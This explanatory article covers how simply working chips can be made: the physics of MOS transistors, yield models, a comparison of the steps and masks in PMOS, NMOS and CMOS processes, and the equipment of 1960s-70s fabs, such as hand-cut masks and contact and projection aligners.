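# Minimum viable chip fabrication: how simply working chips can be made, and how much computing they could supply

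## What does it take to make a chip at all?

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a set of transistors wired together on one piece of semiconductor, nearly always silicon. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and enough of them wired in the right pattern can add numbers, store bits or run a program. The chips in current phones and data centres are made in factories (fabs) that can cost more than ten billion dollars each. Making chips in the 1960s took far less equipment: a furnace, a few patterned masks, some acids and a vacuum chamber for depositing metal. Since 2018, hobbyists and students have made working transistors and small circuits with home-built tools of roughly that kind. The question of minimum viable chip fabrication is how much of a modern fab can be left out while still producing chips that do useful work.

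The answer matters for an economy that machines run without human labour, because it would have to make its own chips to repair its machines and build more of them. If crude equipment can make good enough chips, the economy would need only a small part of today's chip industry; otherwise it would need most of it.

### How the switch works

Nearly all chips use one kind of transistor, the metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor, or MOSFET. The name lists the layers of the original design from top to bottom: a metal electrode (the gate), a thin film of silicon dioxide, and silicon. Two regions of the silicon, the source and the drain, lie on either side of the gate, and the voltage on the gate controls whether current can flow between them.

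Pure silicon conducts badly, so chipmakers dope it by adding small amounts of another element. Phosphorus or arsenic supplies spare electrons and makes the silicon n-type (Peric 2025, *Analog Circuit Design* lecture). Boron leaves the silicon short of electrons and makes it p-type. The gaps, called holes, move like positive charges. In an n-channel transistor, the source and drain are n-type and the silicon between them is p-type. Wherever the two types touch, a thin zone along the boundary loses its mobile charges and becomes insulating. These zones stop current from flowing between the source and drain when the gate is off, even though both sit in the same piece of silicon.

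A positive voltage on the gate pushes holes away from the silicon surface below and draws electrons towards it. At the threshold voltage, enough electrons have collected just under the oxide that a thin layer of the p-type silicon behaves as n-type. This layer, which the MIT OpenCourseWare lectures call the inversion layer, connects the n-type source to the n-type drain and turns the switch on. It disappears when the gate voltage falls below the threshold.

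Swapping the n-type and p-type regions gives a p-channel transistor, which works the same way with the voltages reversed. Circuits that use only p-channel transistors are called PMOS, those that use only n-channel transistors are called NMOS, and those that use both are called CMOS. The C stands for "complementary", because the voltage that turns one type on turns the other off. A CMOS circuit therefore draws very little current when idle, but it requires a longer manufacturing process because one of the two types has to sit in a separately doped patch of the wafer, called a well.

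The doped regions block current everywhere except under the gate. The gate, the insulating oxide and the silicon form a capacitor, and the charge that a given voltage pulls to the silicon's surface is inversely proportional to the oxide's thickness. With a thick oxide, most of the gate voltage drops across the oxide and little of it reaches the silicon. Peric gives 2.6 nanometres, about five atomic layers, as a typical thickness in a 65 nm technology, which yields a capacitance of roughly 13 femtofarads per square micrometre. A 10 nm film yields about 3.5. That still makes a good transistor, but the film has to be free of pinholes over the whole gate, since a single one can short the gate to the silicon. Conveniently, silicon grows its own insulating oxide when heated in oxygen or steam.

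The third requirement is a single crystal of silicon. In *Second IC :)*, Sam Zeloof, who built a chip fab in his family's garage while at school, describes three grades of silicon: amorphous, polycrystalline and single-crystal. Each conducts better than the one before, because breaks in the crystal order scatter electrons, but each is also harder to lay down as a film. Many flat screens have an amorphous silicon transistor behind every pixel, but these transistors are slow. Single-crystal silicon grows only on silicon that is already a single crystal, so chipmakers can't simply coat a cheap surface with it. They start from a wafer, a thin slice cut from one large crystal.

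### The planar process

This manufacturing method dates from 1959. Jean Hoerni, a physicist at Fairchild Semiconductor, proposed leaving the silicon dioxide on the finished wafer to protect the sensitive boundaries between n-type and p-type silicon. The usual view was that the used oxide was contaminated and had to be removed, according to the Computer History Museum's *1959* page on the invention. Hoerni's transistors leaked far less current than earlier ones, and every part of them could be made from one side of the wafer. His colleague Robert Noyce then saw that aluminium lines on top of the oxide could connect the components below. According to a companion page from the museum, this eliminated hand-attached "flying wires" and allowed factories to make chips in volume.

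The process is a loop. One pass goes like this:

1. Grow oxide. The wafer goes into a furnace with oxygen or steam, and its surface turns into silicon dioxide.
2. Coat the oxide with photoresist, a liquid that dries to a light-sensitive film.
3. Expose the film to ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that is opaque in some places and clear in others.
4. Develop it. With one kind of resist the developer washes away the parts that the light reached, with the other kind the parts that stayed dark.
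5. Etch. Hydrofluoric acid eats the bare oxide and stops at the silicon, which leaves windows in the oxide. A solvent then removes the remaining resist.
6. Dope. In a hot furnace, phosphorus or boron diffuses into the silicon through the windows. The oxide blocks it everywhere else.

The wafer then goes through the process again with the next mask. Some passes skip doping and only open a window or shape a layer. Near the end, a vacuum chamber deposits aluminium over the whole surface, and a last round of photolithography and etching removes the aluminium except where it forms the wires.

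The University of California, Santa Barbara teaches a process for making NMOS transistors that uses four mask layers, three alignments, three oxidations, one diffusion and one evaporation of metal, according to its handout *NMOS Process*. In a process of this type, the first mask opens the windows for the source and drain. In a similar teaching lab at UT Austin, the later masks define the thin gate oxide, the contact holes and the metal, and the gate oxidation runs at 1,100 °C.

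Four masks need only three alignments because the first pattern has nothing to line up with. Each later pattern must line up with what is already there, and crude equipment often fails at this. A lens may draw a sharp line but put it in the wrong place. Designers allow for such errors by making regions overlap, but the overlaps make the chip larger and slower.

Industry still follows the same loop but has since replaced several of these steps. Factories now mostly shoot dopants into the silicon as fast ions instead of letting them diffuse in from a hot gas. This gives better control of depth but damages the crystal, so the wafer has to be heated again to repair the damage. Electron-beam lithography draws the pattern on the resist without a mask.

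### Feature size and process node

The feature size of a process is the smallest dimension it can reliably pattern, such as the length of a transistor's gate from source to drain. Transistors with shorter gates generally switch faster, and smaller features let more transistors fit in the same area. Each new generation usually shrank all lengths by 30 per cent, which roughly halved the area of each transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

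Those generations are called process nodes, and each is named by a length. In the 1970s and 1980s, that length was both the gate length and half the spacing between neighbouring metal lines, which were about equal, as Samuel K. Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. From the mid-1990s, manufacturers shortened gates faster than everything else, so transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Later, gates became longer than the node name implied. When Intel changed the shape of its transistors at the 22 nm node in 2011, their gates were 26 nm long and half the metal spacing was 40 nm. So although a "10 µm process" from 1971 has features of about 10 micrometres, hardly anything made with a "7 nm process" measures 7 nm.

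A mature node is an older generation of chipmaking technology that factories still use. The eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, a section of the online US federal code, classes logic chips of the 28 nm generation or older as legacy, or mature, chips, though some analysts draw the line at 22 nm. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) puts mature chips at 88 per cent of worldwide chip sales by volume in 2023, and 40 per cent by value. These shares imply that the average advanced chip sold for about eleven times as much as the average mature one. Machines of all kinds use mature chips. In a government survey of US companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, the average car held over 1,700 chips.

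Mature chips are not necessarily simple, though. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* describes the category as running from 28 nm microcontrollers to 350 nm power components. Even 350 nm is about thirty times finer than the 10 µm that the best-known home-built fab has reached.

### Yield

Making one good transistor is much easier than making a chip full of them. Yield is the share of chips, or of transistors, that work, and two short formulas describe most of its consequences.

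If a chip needs all n of its transistors, and each works independently with probability p, the chip works with probability pⁿ. With 100 transistors and p = 0.99, that is 37 per cent. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,200 transistors by Zeloof's count. About one 4004 in four billion would work at p = 0.99, and one in nine at p = 0.999. For half of the 4004s to work, no more than about one transistor in 3,200 could fail.

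The formula's weak point is its assumption that each transistor works or fails regardless of the others. Zeloof made fifteen chips of 100 transistors each and found at least one on which every transistor worked and at least two on which about 80 per cent did, though he stresses that he has no proper yield data. If each transistor had independently had an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance of any given chip being perfect would have been about two in ten billion. Evidently the failures clustered on certain chips, because some went through the process well and others badly.

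Factories usually count defects per area instead. A defect here is any physical flaw that makes a circuit fail, such as a dust particle, a scratch, a pinhole in an insulator or a bridge of metal between two wires. If defects fall at random with density D, a chip of area A has AD defects on average, and the Poisson distribution gives a probability of exp(−AD) that it has none. At ten defects per square centimetre, a chip of 5 square millimetres (0.05 cm²) has AD = 0.5 and a yield of 61 per cent. A chip with ten times the area has AD = 5 and a yield of 0.7 per cent.

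The two formulas are equivalent. If each transistor occupies an area a, it has no defects with probability p = exp(−aD), and n transistors cover an area A = na.

*Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014), a set of Berkeley course notes, reports that exp(−AD) predicts yield well for chips up to about a quarter of a square centimetre and for AD below 1. Beyond that it is too pessimistic, again because defects cluster, so that many hit the same chip and other chips escape. One alternative in the notes, 1/(1 + AD), assumes strong clustering. It gives 67 per cent for the small chip above, close to the result from exp(−AD), and 17 per cent for the large one, about 25 times as high as exp(−AD) gives. Any forecast of how many large chips a dirty process would deliver is therefore unreliable, but small chips will certainly do far better.

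Defect densities from different steps add up, so the yields of the steps multiply. If a process loses 5 per cent of its chips at each mask, it keeps 81 per cent after four masks and 13 per cent after forty. This is a large part of why the number of masks is a fair measure of a process's difficulty. A short recipe therefore gives a simple fab more working chips, and it also takes less labour. Some losses don't follow these formulas. Someone can skip a step or drop a wafer, and films tend to be uneven near the wafer's edge.

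### Three meanings of "minimum viable"

A process can be minimal in having the fewest steps, the simplest equipment, or the fewest purchased inputs. People who argue about how simple chipmaking could be often confuse these goals, even though pursuing one can make another harder to reach. The Santa Barbara process is very short, with four masks, but the students who run it start from a finished wafer and work in a university laboratory. A fab that grew its own crystals and purified its own acids would buy almost nothing, but it would need far more equipment and steps than one that ordered them.

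Zeloof made his second chip with very little equipment, but he relied on factory-made layers and needed an extra masking step. He used a hotplate, a tube furnace, a lithography apparatus, a microscope and a vacuum chamber for the metal, and his chemicals included water, alcohol and acetone. His transistors have gates of polycrystalline silicon (polysilicon), which is usually deposited using silane, a toxic and explosive gas. He avoided silane by buying wafers that already carried the polysilicon on top of a clean 10 nm gate oxide, the most delicate layer in the transistor. They were $45 for a lot of 25 on eBay. Because the oxide arrived sealed under the polysilicon, he could also leave out the most aggressive cleaning acids. However, he could not grow the thick oxide that normally keeps dopants out of the rest of the wafer, because the long heating would have consumed the polysilicon, and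 he had to add a masking step that the standard process doesn't need.

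## What is the simplest process that gives working logic?

Metal-gate PMOS, which uses four masks, is the simplest process that industry used to make logic chips in volume. It reached the market in 1964, and *MOS/LSI Design and Application* (Carr and Mize, 1972), a Texas Instruments textbook, estimates that it still accounted for about half of all large MOS chips made in 1971. Its successors are faster or draw less power, but they need extra steps, equipment or both.

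### Metal-gate PMOS

The process has the same four masks, three oxidations and one diffusion as Santa Barbara's NMOS teaching process, but it starts from an n-type wafer and the dopant is boron. Once the sources and drains are in place, a long second oxidation builds up 1.35 µm of oxide. The second mask clears this oxide where the gates will go, and a third oxidation grows a clean 120 nm film there. The last two masks pattern the contact holes and the aluminium, which serves as both gates and wires. Commercial processes often used a fifth mask for a protective top coat. Wires can cross without a second metal layer because a strip of boron-doped silicon can carry a signal underneath the aluminium.

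The simplest logic gate, an inverter, has two transistors in series between the supply and ground. One of them, the driver, connects the output to ground when the input turns it on. The other, the load, pulls the output back towards the supply when the driver is off. In basic PMOS the load is an ordinary transistor that stays fully on only if its gate voltage is well beyond the main supply, so the process needs two supplies. Carr and Mize set them at about three and six times the threshold voltage, or −12 V and −24 V.

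Those figures are high because the threshold is high, about −4.1 V in their worked example. They calculate it as

V = Φ − S/C + 2φ − B/C

where C is the capacitance of the gate oxide per unit area. Φ is a built-in voltage that depends on the gate material and the silicon, and for aluminium it is −0.30 V. S is a positive charge that sits where the oxide meets the silicon. It repels the holes that have to gather there, and overcoming it takes 2.75 V. Bringing the surface to the point of inversion (2φ) takes another 0.58 V, and balancing the charge of the dopant atoms just below it (B) takes 0.48 V.

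Charge at the interface contributes two thirds of the high threshold voltage. The aluminium gate, usually given as the cause, contributes only 0.3 V. Early PMOS factories used wafers cut along the (111) crystal plane because makers of the older bipolar transistor already used them. That surface holds more than five times as much charge as the (100) plane. With the same masks and aluminium, a (100) wafer gives a threshold of about −1.9 V.

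The drawback of (100) wafers is that the wiring can more easily switch on unwanted transistors. An aluminium wire on thick oxide also acts as a gate, and at a high enough voltage it switches on a transistor underneath. This happens at about −37 V on (111) silicon, well beyond the −24 V supply, but at about −13 V on (100) silicon, only about 1 V beyond the larger supply of −12 V.

### The self-aligned silicon gate

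Three researchers at Bell Labs replaced the aluminium gate with polysilicon in 1967, according to the Computer History Museum's *1968*. Federico Faggin and Thomas Klein then developed this into a factory process at Fairchild. A gate of boron-doped polysilicon changes Φ from −0.30 V to +0.60 V, which brings the threshold 0.9 V closer to zero. Carr and Mize get a threshold of about −2.5 V on (111) silicon, partly because they also assume a thinner oxide, and the supply voltages fall to −7.5 V and −15 V. In an interview on the site 1000bit, Faggin recalled that the lower threshold was a big advantage because engineers could not yet control the interface charge well.

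Using polysilicon for the gate also changes the order of the steps. Aluminium can't withstand a diffusion furnace at over 1,000 °C, so it has to go on after the sources and drains are formed, and its mask has to line up with them. Carr and Mize allow an overlap of 0.2 mil (about 5 µm) so that a slightly misplaced gate still covers the whole channel. Polysilicon can withstand the furnace, so the factory can pattern the gate first and use it as part of the stencil for the doping. The source and drain then form at the gate's edges even if the mask was slightly off, which is called self-alignment. An overlap of about 1.8 µm remains because the boron spreads sideways under the gate.

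The gate and drain form an unwanted capacitor where they overlap. With Carr and Mize's oxides, the aluminium gate's overlap adds about 1.5 femtofarads per micrometre of transistor width, and the silicon gate's about 0.6. The overlap at the drain affects speed more than expected from these figures, because when the gate voltage swings one way, the drain voltage swings the other, and the previous stage has to supply charge for both swings.

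According to Carr and Mize, the silicon gate can make circuits up to 50 per cent faster and reduce chip area by up to 50 per cent, since the polysilicon also provides a third level of wiring. In *A faster generation of MOS devices with low thresholds*, Faggin and Klein (1969) reported three times the speed, an area saving similar to Carr and Mize's, and thresholds as low as 0.4 V. Fairchild was about to use the process in nearly all its new MOS circuits, so Faggin and Klein's figures probably show it at its best.

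Faggin and Klein also say that the number of masking steps stays the same. A student's account, *Microfabrication of a Wafer*, supports this. Its silicon-gate process has four mask levels (active area, gate, contacts and metal) and produced transistors and an inverter. The extra work is depositing the polysilicon and insulating it from the aluminium above. Commercial versions added masks for other reasons. The Intel 4004 needed six, according to *History of 4004*, by Faggin, Hoff and colleagues. One let polysilicon touch doped silicon directly, which saved area, and another was for scratch protection. None of the chips on the first 4004 wafers worked, because the factory had left out the direct-contact step.

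Ion implantation can achieve self-alignment with an aluminium gate. The wafer stays cool enough for the aluminium to stay in place while boron ions extend the source and drain to the edge of the gate. Heating the wafer to 400–500 °C for half an hour then repairs the damage from implantation. Carr and Mize say the method reduces gate-to-drain capacitance by a factor of about 40, but it needs an ion accelerator, which they describe as sophisticated and expensive.

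### NMOS and the depletion load

Electrons are almost three times as mobile as holes in the conducting layer under the gate, so NMOS is faster than PMOS for the same layout. PMOS still came first because the positive charge at the interface attracts electrons, which makes n-channel transistors hard to turn off and p-channel transistors hard to turn on. In Carr and Mize's example, an n-channel transistor with an aluminium gate has a threshold of −0.34 V, so it conducts with no voltage on its gate. In NMOS, the same charge also creates a conducting layer under the thick oxide that shorts neighbouring transistors together.

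A p-type silicon gate raises the transistors' threshold voltage to +0.56 V, and adding boron between the transistors prevents shorts between them. Applying a constant voltage to the wafer also shifts the threshold, but this requires another power supply.

A depletion transistor conducts even with no voltage between its gate and source, which makes it a poor driver but a very good load. An ordinary load with its gate on the main supply leaves the output one threshold voltage below that supply, and avoiding this takes a second supply. A depletion load has its gate connected to its own source, so it stays on and pulls the output up to the full voltage from a single supply, which can be as low as 5 V. It also takes less space. Carr and Mize's depletion-load inverter measures about 140 by 64 µm, a third less area than their version with an ordinary load and two supplies.

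Putting both kinds of transistor on one chip takes one more mask. The mask shields either the drivers or the loads while an implant shifts the threshold of the others. The dose is small. In Carr and Mize's PMOS example, 10¹² boron atoms per square centimetre are enough, and a beam of 10 nanoamperes per square centimetre delivers them in 16 seconds.

### CMOS

CMOS replaces the load with a transistor of the opposite type, driven by the same input, so one of the two is off whenever the input is steady. Carr and Mize count two more masks and two more diffusions for CMOS than for PMOS. UMBC's lecture *CMOS Processing* lists six masks: well, polysilicon, n-type doping, p-type doping, contacts and metal. A CMOS chip can run from a single supply at any voltage above the higher of its two thresholds, and it tolerates electrical noise of about 40 per cent of the supply voltage. It is less dense because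 the two types of transistor need space between them.

Each additional doping step also adds a chance of ruining the wafer. Lee and Lin (2008), in *EE410 Layout Design*, investigated a CMOS run at Stanford and found roughly ten times the intended dose of boron in the drains. The drains of the n-channel transistors had become p-type.

| | Metal-gate PMOS | Silicon-gate PMOS | Depletion-load NMOS | CMOS |
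|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, without top coat | 4 | 4 or 5 | about 5 | 6 or 7 |
| Main hot steps | 3 oxidations, 1 diffusion | 2 oxidations, polysilicon deposition, 1 diffusion | as silicon-gate PMOS, plus an anneal after the implant | as NMOS, plus a long heating to form the wells |
| Doping | diffusion | diffusion | diffusion and implant, or implants only | diffusions or implants |
| Supply | −12 V and −24 V | −7.5 V and −15 V | 5 V | 10 V in Carr and Mize's example |
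| What the extra steps buy | – | less stray capacitance, lower threshold, denser wiring | faster carriers, one supply, full output voltage | almost no standing current |

### Stanford's shorter recipe

Stanford's chipmaking course, EE410, allows a comparison of CMOS and NMOS within one laboratory. Its students made CMOS until 2015 and depletion-load NMOS from 2016, according to the Stanford Nanofabrication Facility. Shulaker, Park and colleagues, in *A quick turnaround device process*, give the step counts for the old process and their redesign:

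| | CMOS | Depletion-load NMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Photolithography layers | 7 | 5 |
| Implants | 4 | 3 |
| Depositions | 4 | 1 |
| Furnace steps | 4 | 1 |
| Contact-hole etches | 1 | 1 |

The process was meant to take less than five days in total. An earlier CMOS manual, the Stanford Nanofabrication Facility's *EE410 CMOS Process Documents* (2008), spreads the work over six weeks of lab sessions.

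They also aimed for a yield above 99.9999 per cent. If that means the share of transistors that work, and failures are independent, 99.8 per cent of chips with 2,300 transistors would be perfect, and 37 per cent of chips with a million. That yield was a target, and the laboratory's description claims only that the process "routinely produces functional devices". Students elsewhere do seem able to make simple NMOS work. *E143 Lab Report 1* (Hui, Aggarwal and Hsieh, 2025) reports a fully functional wafer from a Berkeley course's NMOS process, with most measurements within 10 per cent of what the students expected.

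The Stanford process is short because it grows one oxide and keeps it. Shulaker and Park, in *NMOS-Depletion Mode Process for EE410*, describe the whole sequence:

1. Grow 30 nm of gate oxide at 900 °C.
2. Implant boron where the drivers will be, to raise their threshold. The loads keep the threshold that the wafer's own doping gives them.
3. Implant a much larger dose of boron between the transistors to isolate them.
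4. Implant arsenic for the sources and drains.
5. Heat the wafer to 1,050 °C for 15 seconds, which drives in the dopants and repairs the oxide.
6. Etch contact holes through the oxide.
7. Deposit a single layer of titanium and platinum for the gates, contacts and wires.

Diffusion requires growing and patterning a thick oxide to block the dopant, because photoresist would burn in the furnace. Ion implantation removes most of the furnace work, because photoresist is enough to block the ions, which pass straight through the thin oxide elsewhere.

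The process is slightly longer than the table suggests, because the table omits a preliminary mask for alignment marks and two brief anneals. More importantly, the students depend on advanced equipment. The metal gate goes on after the source and drain, so it is not self-aligned. This works because the laboratory's stepper, a machine that projects the pattern onto one small part of the wafer at a time, places each layer to within about 50 nm. The students also send their wafers to an outside company for all three implants. Someone with a furnace but no accelerator would find the PMOS recipe of 1964 easier to copy, even though it has more hot steps. Stanford later returned to a longer process, and the run card in the Stanford Nanofabrication Facility's *2019 EE312 NMOS Process Report* (2019) is for a version with LOCOS, a method of growing thick oxide between the transistors.

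### The cost of leaving out CMOS

When the driver of a PMOS or NMOS gate is on, it holds the output near ground while the load goes on supplying current. The current flows for as long as the output stays there, even if the chip is doing nothing. For a depletion load it is

I = ½ μC (W/L) V²

where μ is the mobility of the carriers, C the oxide capacitance per unit area, W/L the ratio of the load's width to its length, and V its threshold voltage.

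Carr and Mize give all the values for a PMOS inverter on a 17 V supply: a mobility of 170 cm² per volt-second, an oxide capacitance of 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ farads per square centimetre, a W/L of 0.25 and a load threshold of 6.9 V. The resulting current is 29 microamperes and the power is 0.5 milliwatts. For NMOS on a 5 V supply, it is reasonable to assume a mobility of 500 cm² per volt-second and a load threshold of −3 V. With the same oxide and W/L, the current is 16 microamperes and the power is 0.08 milliwatts.

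At any moment about half of a chip's gates have their driver on, so the totals are roughly:

| | PMOS, 17 V | NMOS, 5 V | CMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate, driver on | 0.5 mW | 0.08 mW | tens of nanowatts |
| 2,000 gates | 0.5 W | 0.08 W | under 0.1 mW |
| 1 million gates | 250 W | 41 W | tens of milliwatts |

The CMOS column scales up Carr and Mize's figure of a few microwatts for 100 gates. It leaves out the power that any chip uses when its gates switch.

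The standing power hardly matters for 2,000 gates. A million gates of this size would not fit on one chip, because at 140 by 64 µm each they would cover 89 square centimetres, more than a whole 100 mm wafer. Shrinking them tenfold in each direction would fit the million PMOS gates into less than one square centimetre. They would still give off 250 W if the voltages and the oxide stayed the same, because the current depends on the ratio W/L, which would not change. A single-type process therefore suits coarse, small chips much better than fine, dense ones.

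Weaker loads reduce the standing current but slow the circuit in proportion. The load has to charge the wires and gates that follow it, and at 16 microamperes it needs about 30 nanoseconds to charge 0.1 picofarads to 5 V. Cutting the current to a tenth would also cut the power to a tenth, but charging would take about 300 nanoseconds. That is easily fast enough for a controller that only has to react within milliseconds.

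Dynamic logic is another way to let a PMOS or NMOS chip run with almost no standing current. Clock signals first charge an output, then let the inputs discharge it. The right sequence of clocks leaves no path from the supply to ground. The designer has to provide several clocks, which must keep running because the stored charge leaks away.

### Which circuits each process can make

All four processes can make any logic function. In PMOS and NMOS, the drivers can be wired in parallel, so that any one of them can pull the output to ground, or in series, so that all of them must be on to do so. In NMOS, with the higher voltage standing for 1, parallel drivers make a NOR gate and series drivers make a NAND gate. Drivers in series have to be wider to overpower the load, so the NOR gate is smaller. Either type of gate is enough to build any other logic function. Shulaker and colleagues laid out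 both, along with latches, a decoder and ring oscillators (loops of inverters that test switching speed).

Static memory also works in every process. The usual cell has six transistors, four forming two inverters that feed each other and two for access. In a single-type process, one of the two inverters always draws current, so with the 5 V load above, a kilobyte would use about 0.7 W. Intel sold a 256-bit static memory in silicon-gate PMOS, the 1101, though EEJournal describes it as too slow and too small for the main memory of large computers.

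Dynamic memory stores each bit as charge on a transistor's gate, so the cell needs no standing current, but the charge leaks away unless it is rewritten in time. Faggin and colleagues recount that Intel's early cell had three transistors and took less area than a six-transistor shift-register cell. Shift registers, which pass bits along a line, can also store bits as charge. Carr and Mize show one that holds 1,024 bits with about 6,000 transistors on a chip 3.8 mm square.

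Permanent program storage is the easiest memory to make. In metal-gate PMOS, the second mask sets where the oxide is thin enough for a transistor to work, so the same mask can write a program into an array of cells without adding a step. Changing the program means making a new mask and processing new wafers. Silicon-gate processes can make reprogrammable memory, which stores charge on an isolated piece of polysilicon inside the oxide. Carr and Mize cite figures showing that the charge lasts more than ten years at 125 °C. A voltage pulse writes the cell and ultraviolet light erases it.

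## What did the chip factories of the 1960s and 1970s need?

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, a chip factory cost about $4 million, or $31 million in 2024 money, according to an article on SemiWiki. A modern one costs several hundred times as much. The factories of that time made the first microprocessors, and earlier ones made the logic chips that flew to the Moon. They used hand-cut masks and hardly any computers, and had little protection against dust.

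### Three products

The Apollo Guidance Computer steered the spacecraft to the Moon and back. According to the Computer History Museum (2017), each computer contained about 4,000 chips, and its designers at MIT chose Fairchild's "Type G" for the logic in 1962. The Type G was a single NOR gate with three inputs and three older bipolar transistors, one per input, so the whole computer had roughly 12,000 transistors.

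Early chips replaced only a handful of components each and cost many times as much as those components, so the main buyers were military and aerospace projects that needed small, light electronics, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. EEJournal reports that the US Navy ordered 64 hand-built NOR gates from Texas Instruments at $1,000 each. Fairchild's price for a gate fell from $120 in December 1961 to $10 in October 1962, according to RadioLocman's *No Electronics, No Moon Landing*. The Apollo computer project needed 200,000 of Fairchild's circuits and was the largest user of chips through 1965, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*.

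A factory can make such small chips with a very bad process. If one transistor in ten failed at random, 73 per cent of three-transistor gates would work, so making about 5,500 gates and throwing away the bad ones would yield enough for an Apollo computer. A single chip with all 12,000 transistors would essentially never work at that failure rate. But someone then has to package, test and wire up 4,000 separate chips.

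The Intel 4004, introduced in November 1971, put a whole processor on one chip. According to Halfhill (2006), in *The Intel 4004's 35th Anniversary*, it had 2,250 transistors and ran at 740 kHz, and Intel made it in a 10 µm PMOS process on two-inch wafers. The Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor* gives 2,300 transistors. Intel had struggled with yield on simpler products. Early production of its 1101 memory gave only two working chips per wafer, according to Elektor's *The Birth of the Microprocessor*.

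The third case is the 6502 of 1975, the processor in the Apple II and many other home computers. MOS Technology, a small maker of calculator chips in Pennsylvania, produced it with a team that had just left Motorola. *Development of the MOS Technology 6502* (Sachs, 2022) lists 3,510 transistors and 1,018 depletion loads on a chip of 4.27 by 4.65 mm. MOS Technology made it on three-inch wafers in a depletion-load NMOS process with seven masks, about 50 steps and a shortest gate of 8.9 µm. The 6502 ran at 1 MHz, the same as Motorola's 6800, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*.

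The 6502 sold for $25. The 6800 cost nearly $200 at the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *6502 Micro-processor*, though Sachs gives $360 for the first small orders a year earlier. Chuck Peddle, who led the 6502 project, attributed the low price to high yield in EE Times' *Does The Country Need A Good $20 Microprocessor?* (1975). In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of William David “Bill” Mensch, Jr* (2014), Mensch, one of the chip's designers, remembered about 100 good chips per wafer. About 200 chips of that size fit on a three-inch wafer, so roughly half worked. Even so, MOS Technology had few working chips to spare at first. It launched the 6502 by selling chips out of two glass jars, and Peddle later admitted to IEEE Spectrum that only the chips in the top layers worked.

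### Masks cut by hand

General Micro-electronics (GM-e), an early MOS company, had a mask shop that needed only drawing tools, a knife and cameras. The Computer History Museum's *Mask Making facility at GM-e (1964)* (2017) describes the procedure:

1. A designer drew all layers of the circuit on plastic film at 500 times real size, so that one millimetre of chip took up half a metre.
2. For each layer, a worker laid a sheet of Rubylith, a clear film with a red coating, over the drawing. A knife on rails cut along the lines, through the coating but not the film, and the worker peeled off the red wherever light was to pass.
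3. A camera shrank this artwork 50 times onto a small glass plate, which left it at ten times real size.
4. Four cameras on one carriage, each holding the plate for a different layer, copied the patterns onto four large glass plates at 20 times real size. The operator moved the carriage by hand to the next position, read off the rails, and flashed the cameras again until the large plates were full of copies.
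5. Another camera shrank the large plates 20 times, which gave masks at real size.

Hand cutting could be accurate to micrometres because the cameras shrank the cutter's errors along with the drawing. If the knife strayed by half a millimetre, the edge on the chip moved by one micrometre. Errors in placing the copies mattered more, but the four cameras moved together, so a misplaced copy was off by the same amount on all four masks and its layers still lined up. The rail-mounted machines for cutting and copying came from map-making.

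### Printing by contact and by projection

The factory then had to print the mask's pattern onto the wafer. As Burbank explains in *The Near Impossibility of Making a Microchip* (1999), the finest details were about ten wavelengths of ultraviolet light across, so a gap between mask and wafer would have blurred them. Printing machines called aligners clamped the two together. They were simple enough that by the mid-1960s many chipmakers built their own for about $10,000 each.

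But dust got caught between the mask and the wafer. It spoiled the chip underneath and often damaged the mask, which then printed the same flaw on every later wafer. Masks lasted about six to ten uses, so a seven-mask process wore out roughly one mask per wafer. A former engineer at the optical company Perkin-Elmer told Burbank that chipmakers were buying masks by the truckload and sending them to landfill.

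Proximity printing avoids the wear by leaving a small gap between the mask and the wafer, which makes the image somewhat less sharp. The 6502's features were coarse enough to tolerate this, and Mensch recalled that a good mask could print hundreds of wafers. Proximity printing became inadequate only as features shrank in the later 1970s, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Appearance of projection aligners for lithography*.

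Projection printing keeps the mask well away from the wafer and projects an image of the mask onto it. Perkin-Elmer first tried this with lenses, under a 1967 US Air Force contract. Glass bends each wavelength differently, so the machine needed 16 lens elements and even then worked only in a narrow band of ultraviolet. So little visible light came through that operators needed night-vision equipment to line up the wafer.

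Mirrors reflect all wavelengths in the same way. Abe Offner, an optical designer at Perkin-Elmer, found an arrangement of two spherical mirrors whose distortions cancel within a thin ring. Perkin-Elmer's next machine, the Micralign, lit a curved slit about a millimetre wide within that ring and swept the mask and wafer through it together in 10 to 12 seconds. Masks now lasted at least 100,000 exposures. Texas Instruments bought the first Micralign in 1974 for $98,000, about ten times the cost of a home-made contact aligner.

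The effect on yield was larger than the saving on masks. Burbank gives figures for three kinds of chip, the first two from a consulting firm's 1975 report. The last two columns below follow from the formula exp(−AD).

| Chip | Area | Yield, contact | Yield, projection | Defects per chip, contact | Defects per chip, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small logic chip (SN7400 series) | 1.1 mm² | 75% | 90% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
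| Four-function calculator | 12.6 mm² | 30% | 65% | 1.20 | 0.43 |
| Intel 8086 or 8088 processor | about 26 mm² | 20% | 60% | 1.61 | 0.51 |

In all three cases projection removed roughly two thirds of the fatal defects. That tripled the output of the processor but raised the output of the small logic chip by only a fifth. A fab that makes only small chips can therefore print by contact and lose little output, though it will wear out its masks. These figures are industry averages at best, and the Chip History Center's *Perkin Elmer Micralign Projection Mask Alignment System* reports lower yields for the older aligners, of 10 to 20 per cent and often nearer zero.

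Projection printing's contribution to the success of the 6502 is less clear. Peddle credited the technique in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Charles Ingerham “Chuck” Peddle* (2014), but the evidence that Sachs collected suggests otherwise, at least for the first chips. A colleague remembered that MOS Technology was still printing its three-inch wafers by contact in 1974, while it prepared the Perkin-Elmer machines for four-inch wafers. Process notes from the spring of 1975 include a step for bringing the wafer and mask into contact. Mensch remembered proximity printing.

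Mensch gave a different reason for the yield: a method of repairing masks that the company called "spot knocking". Two copies of a mask rarely have a hole in the same place, so a worker can find the holes by comparing copies, then cover each one with a dab of ink. Sachs adds that Mensch's layout rules also allowed for more variation in the process than was usual.

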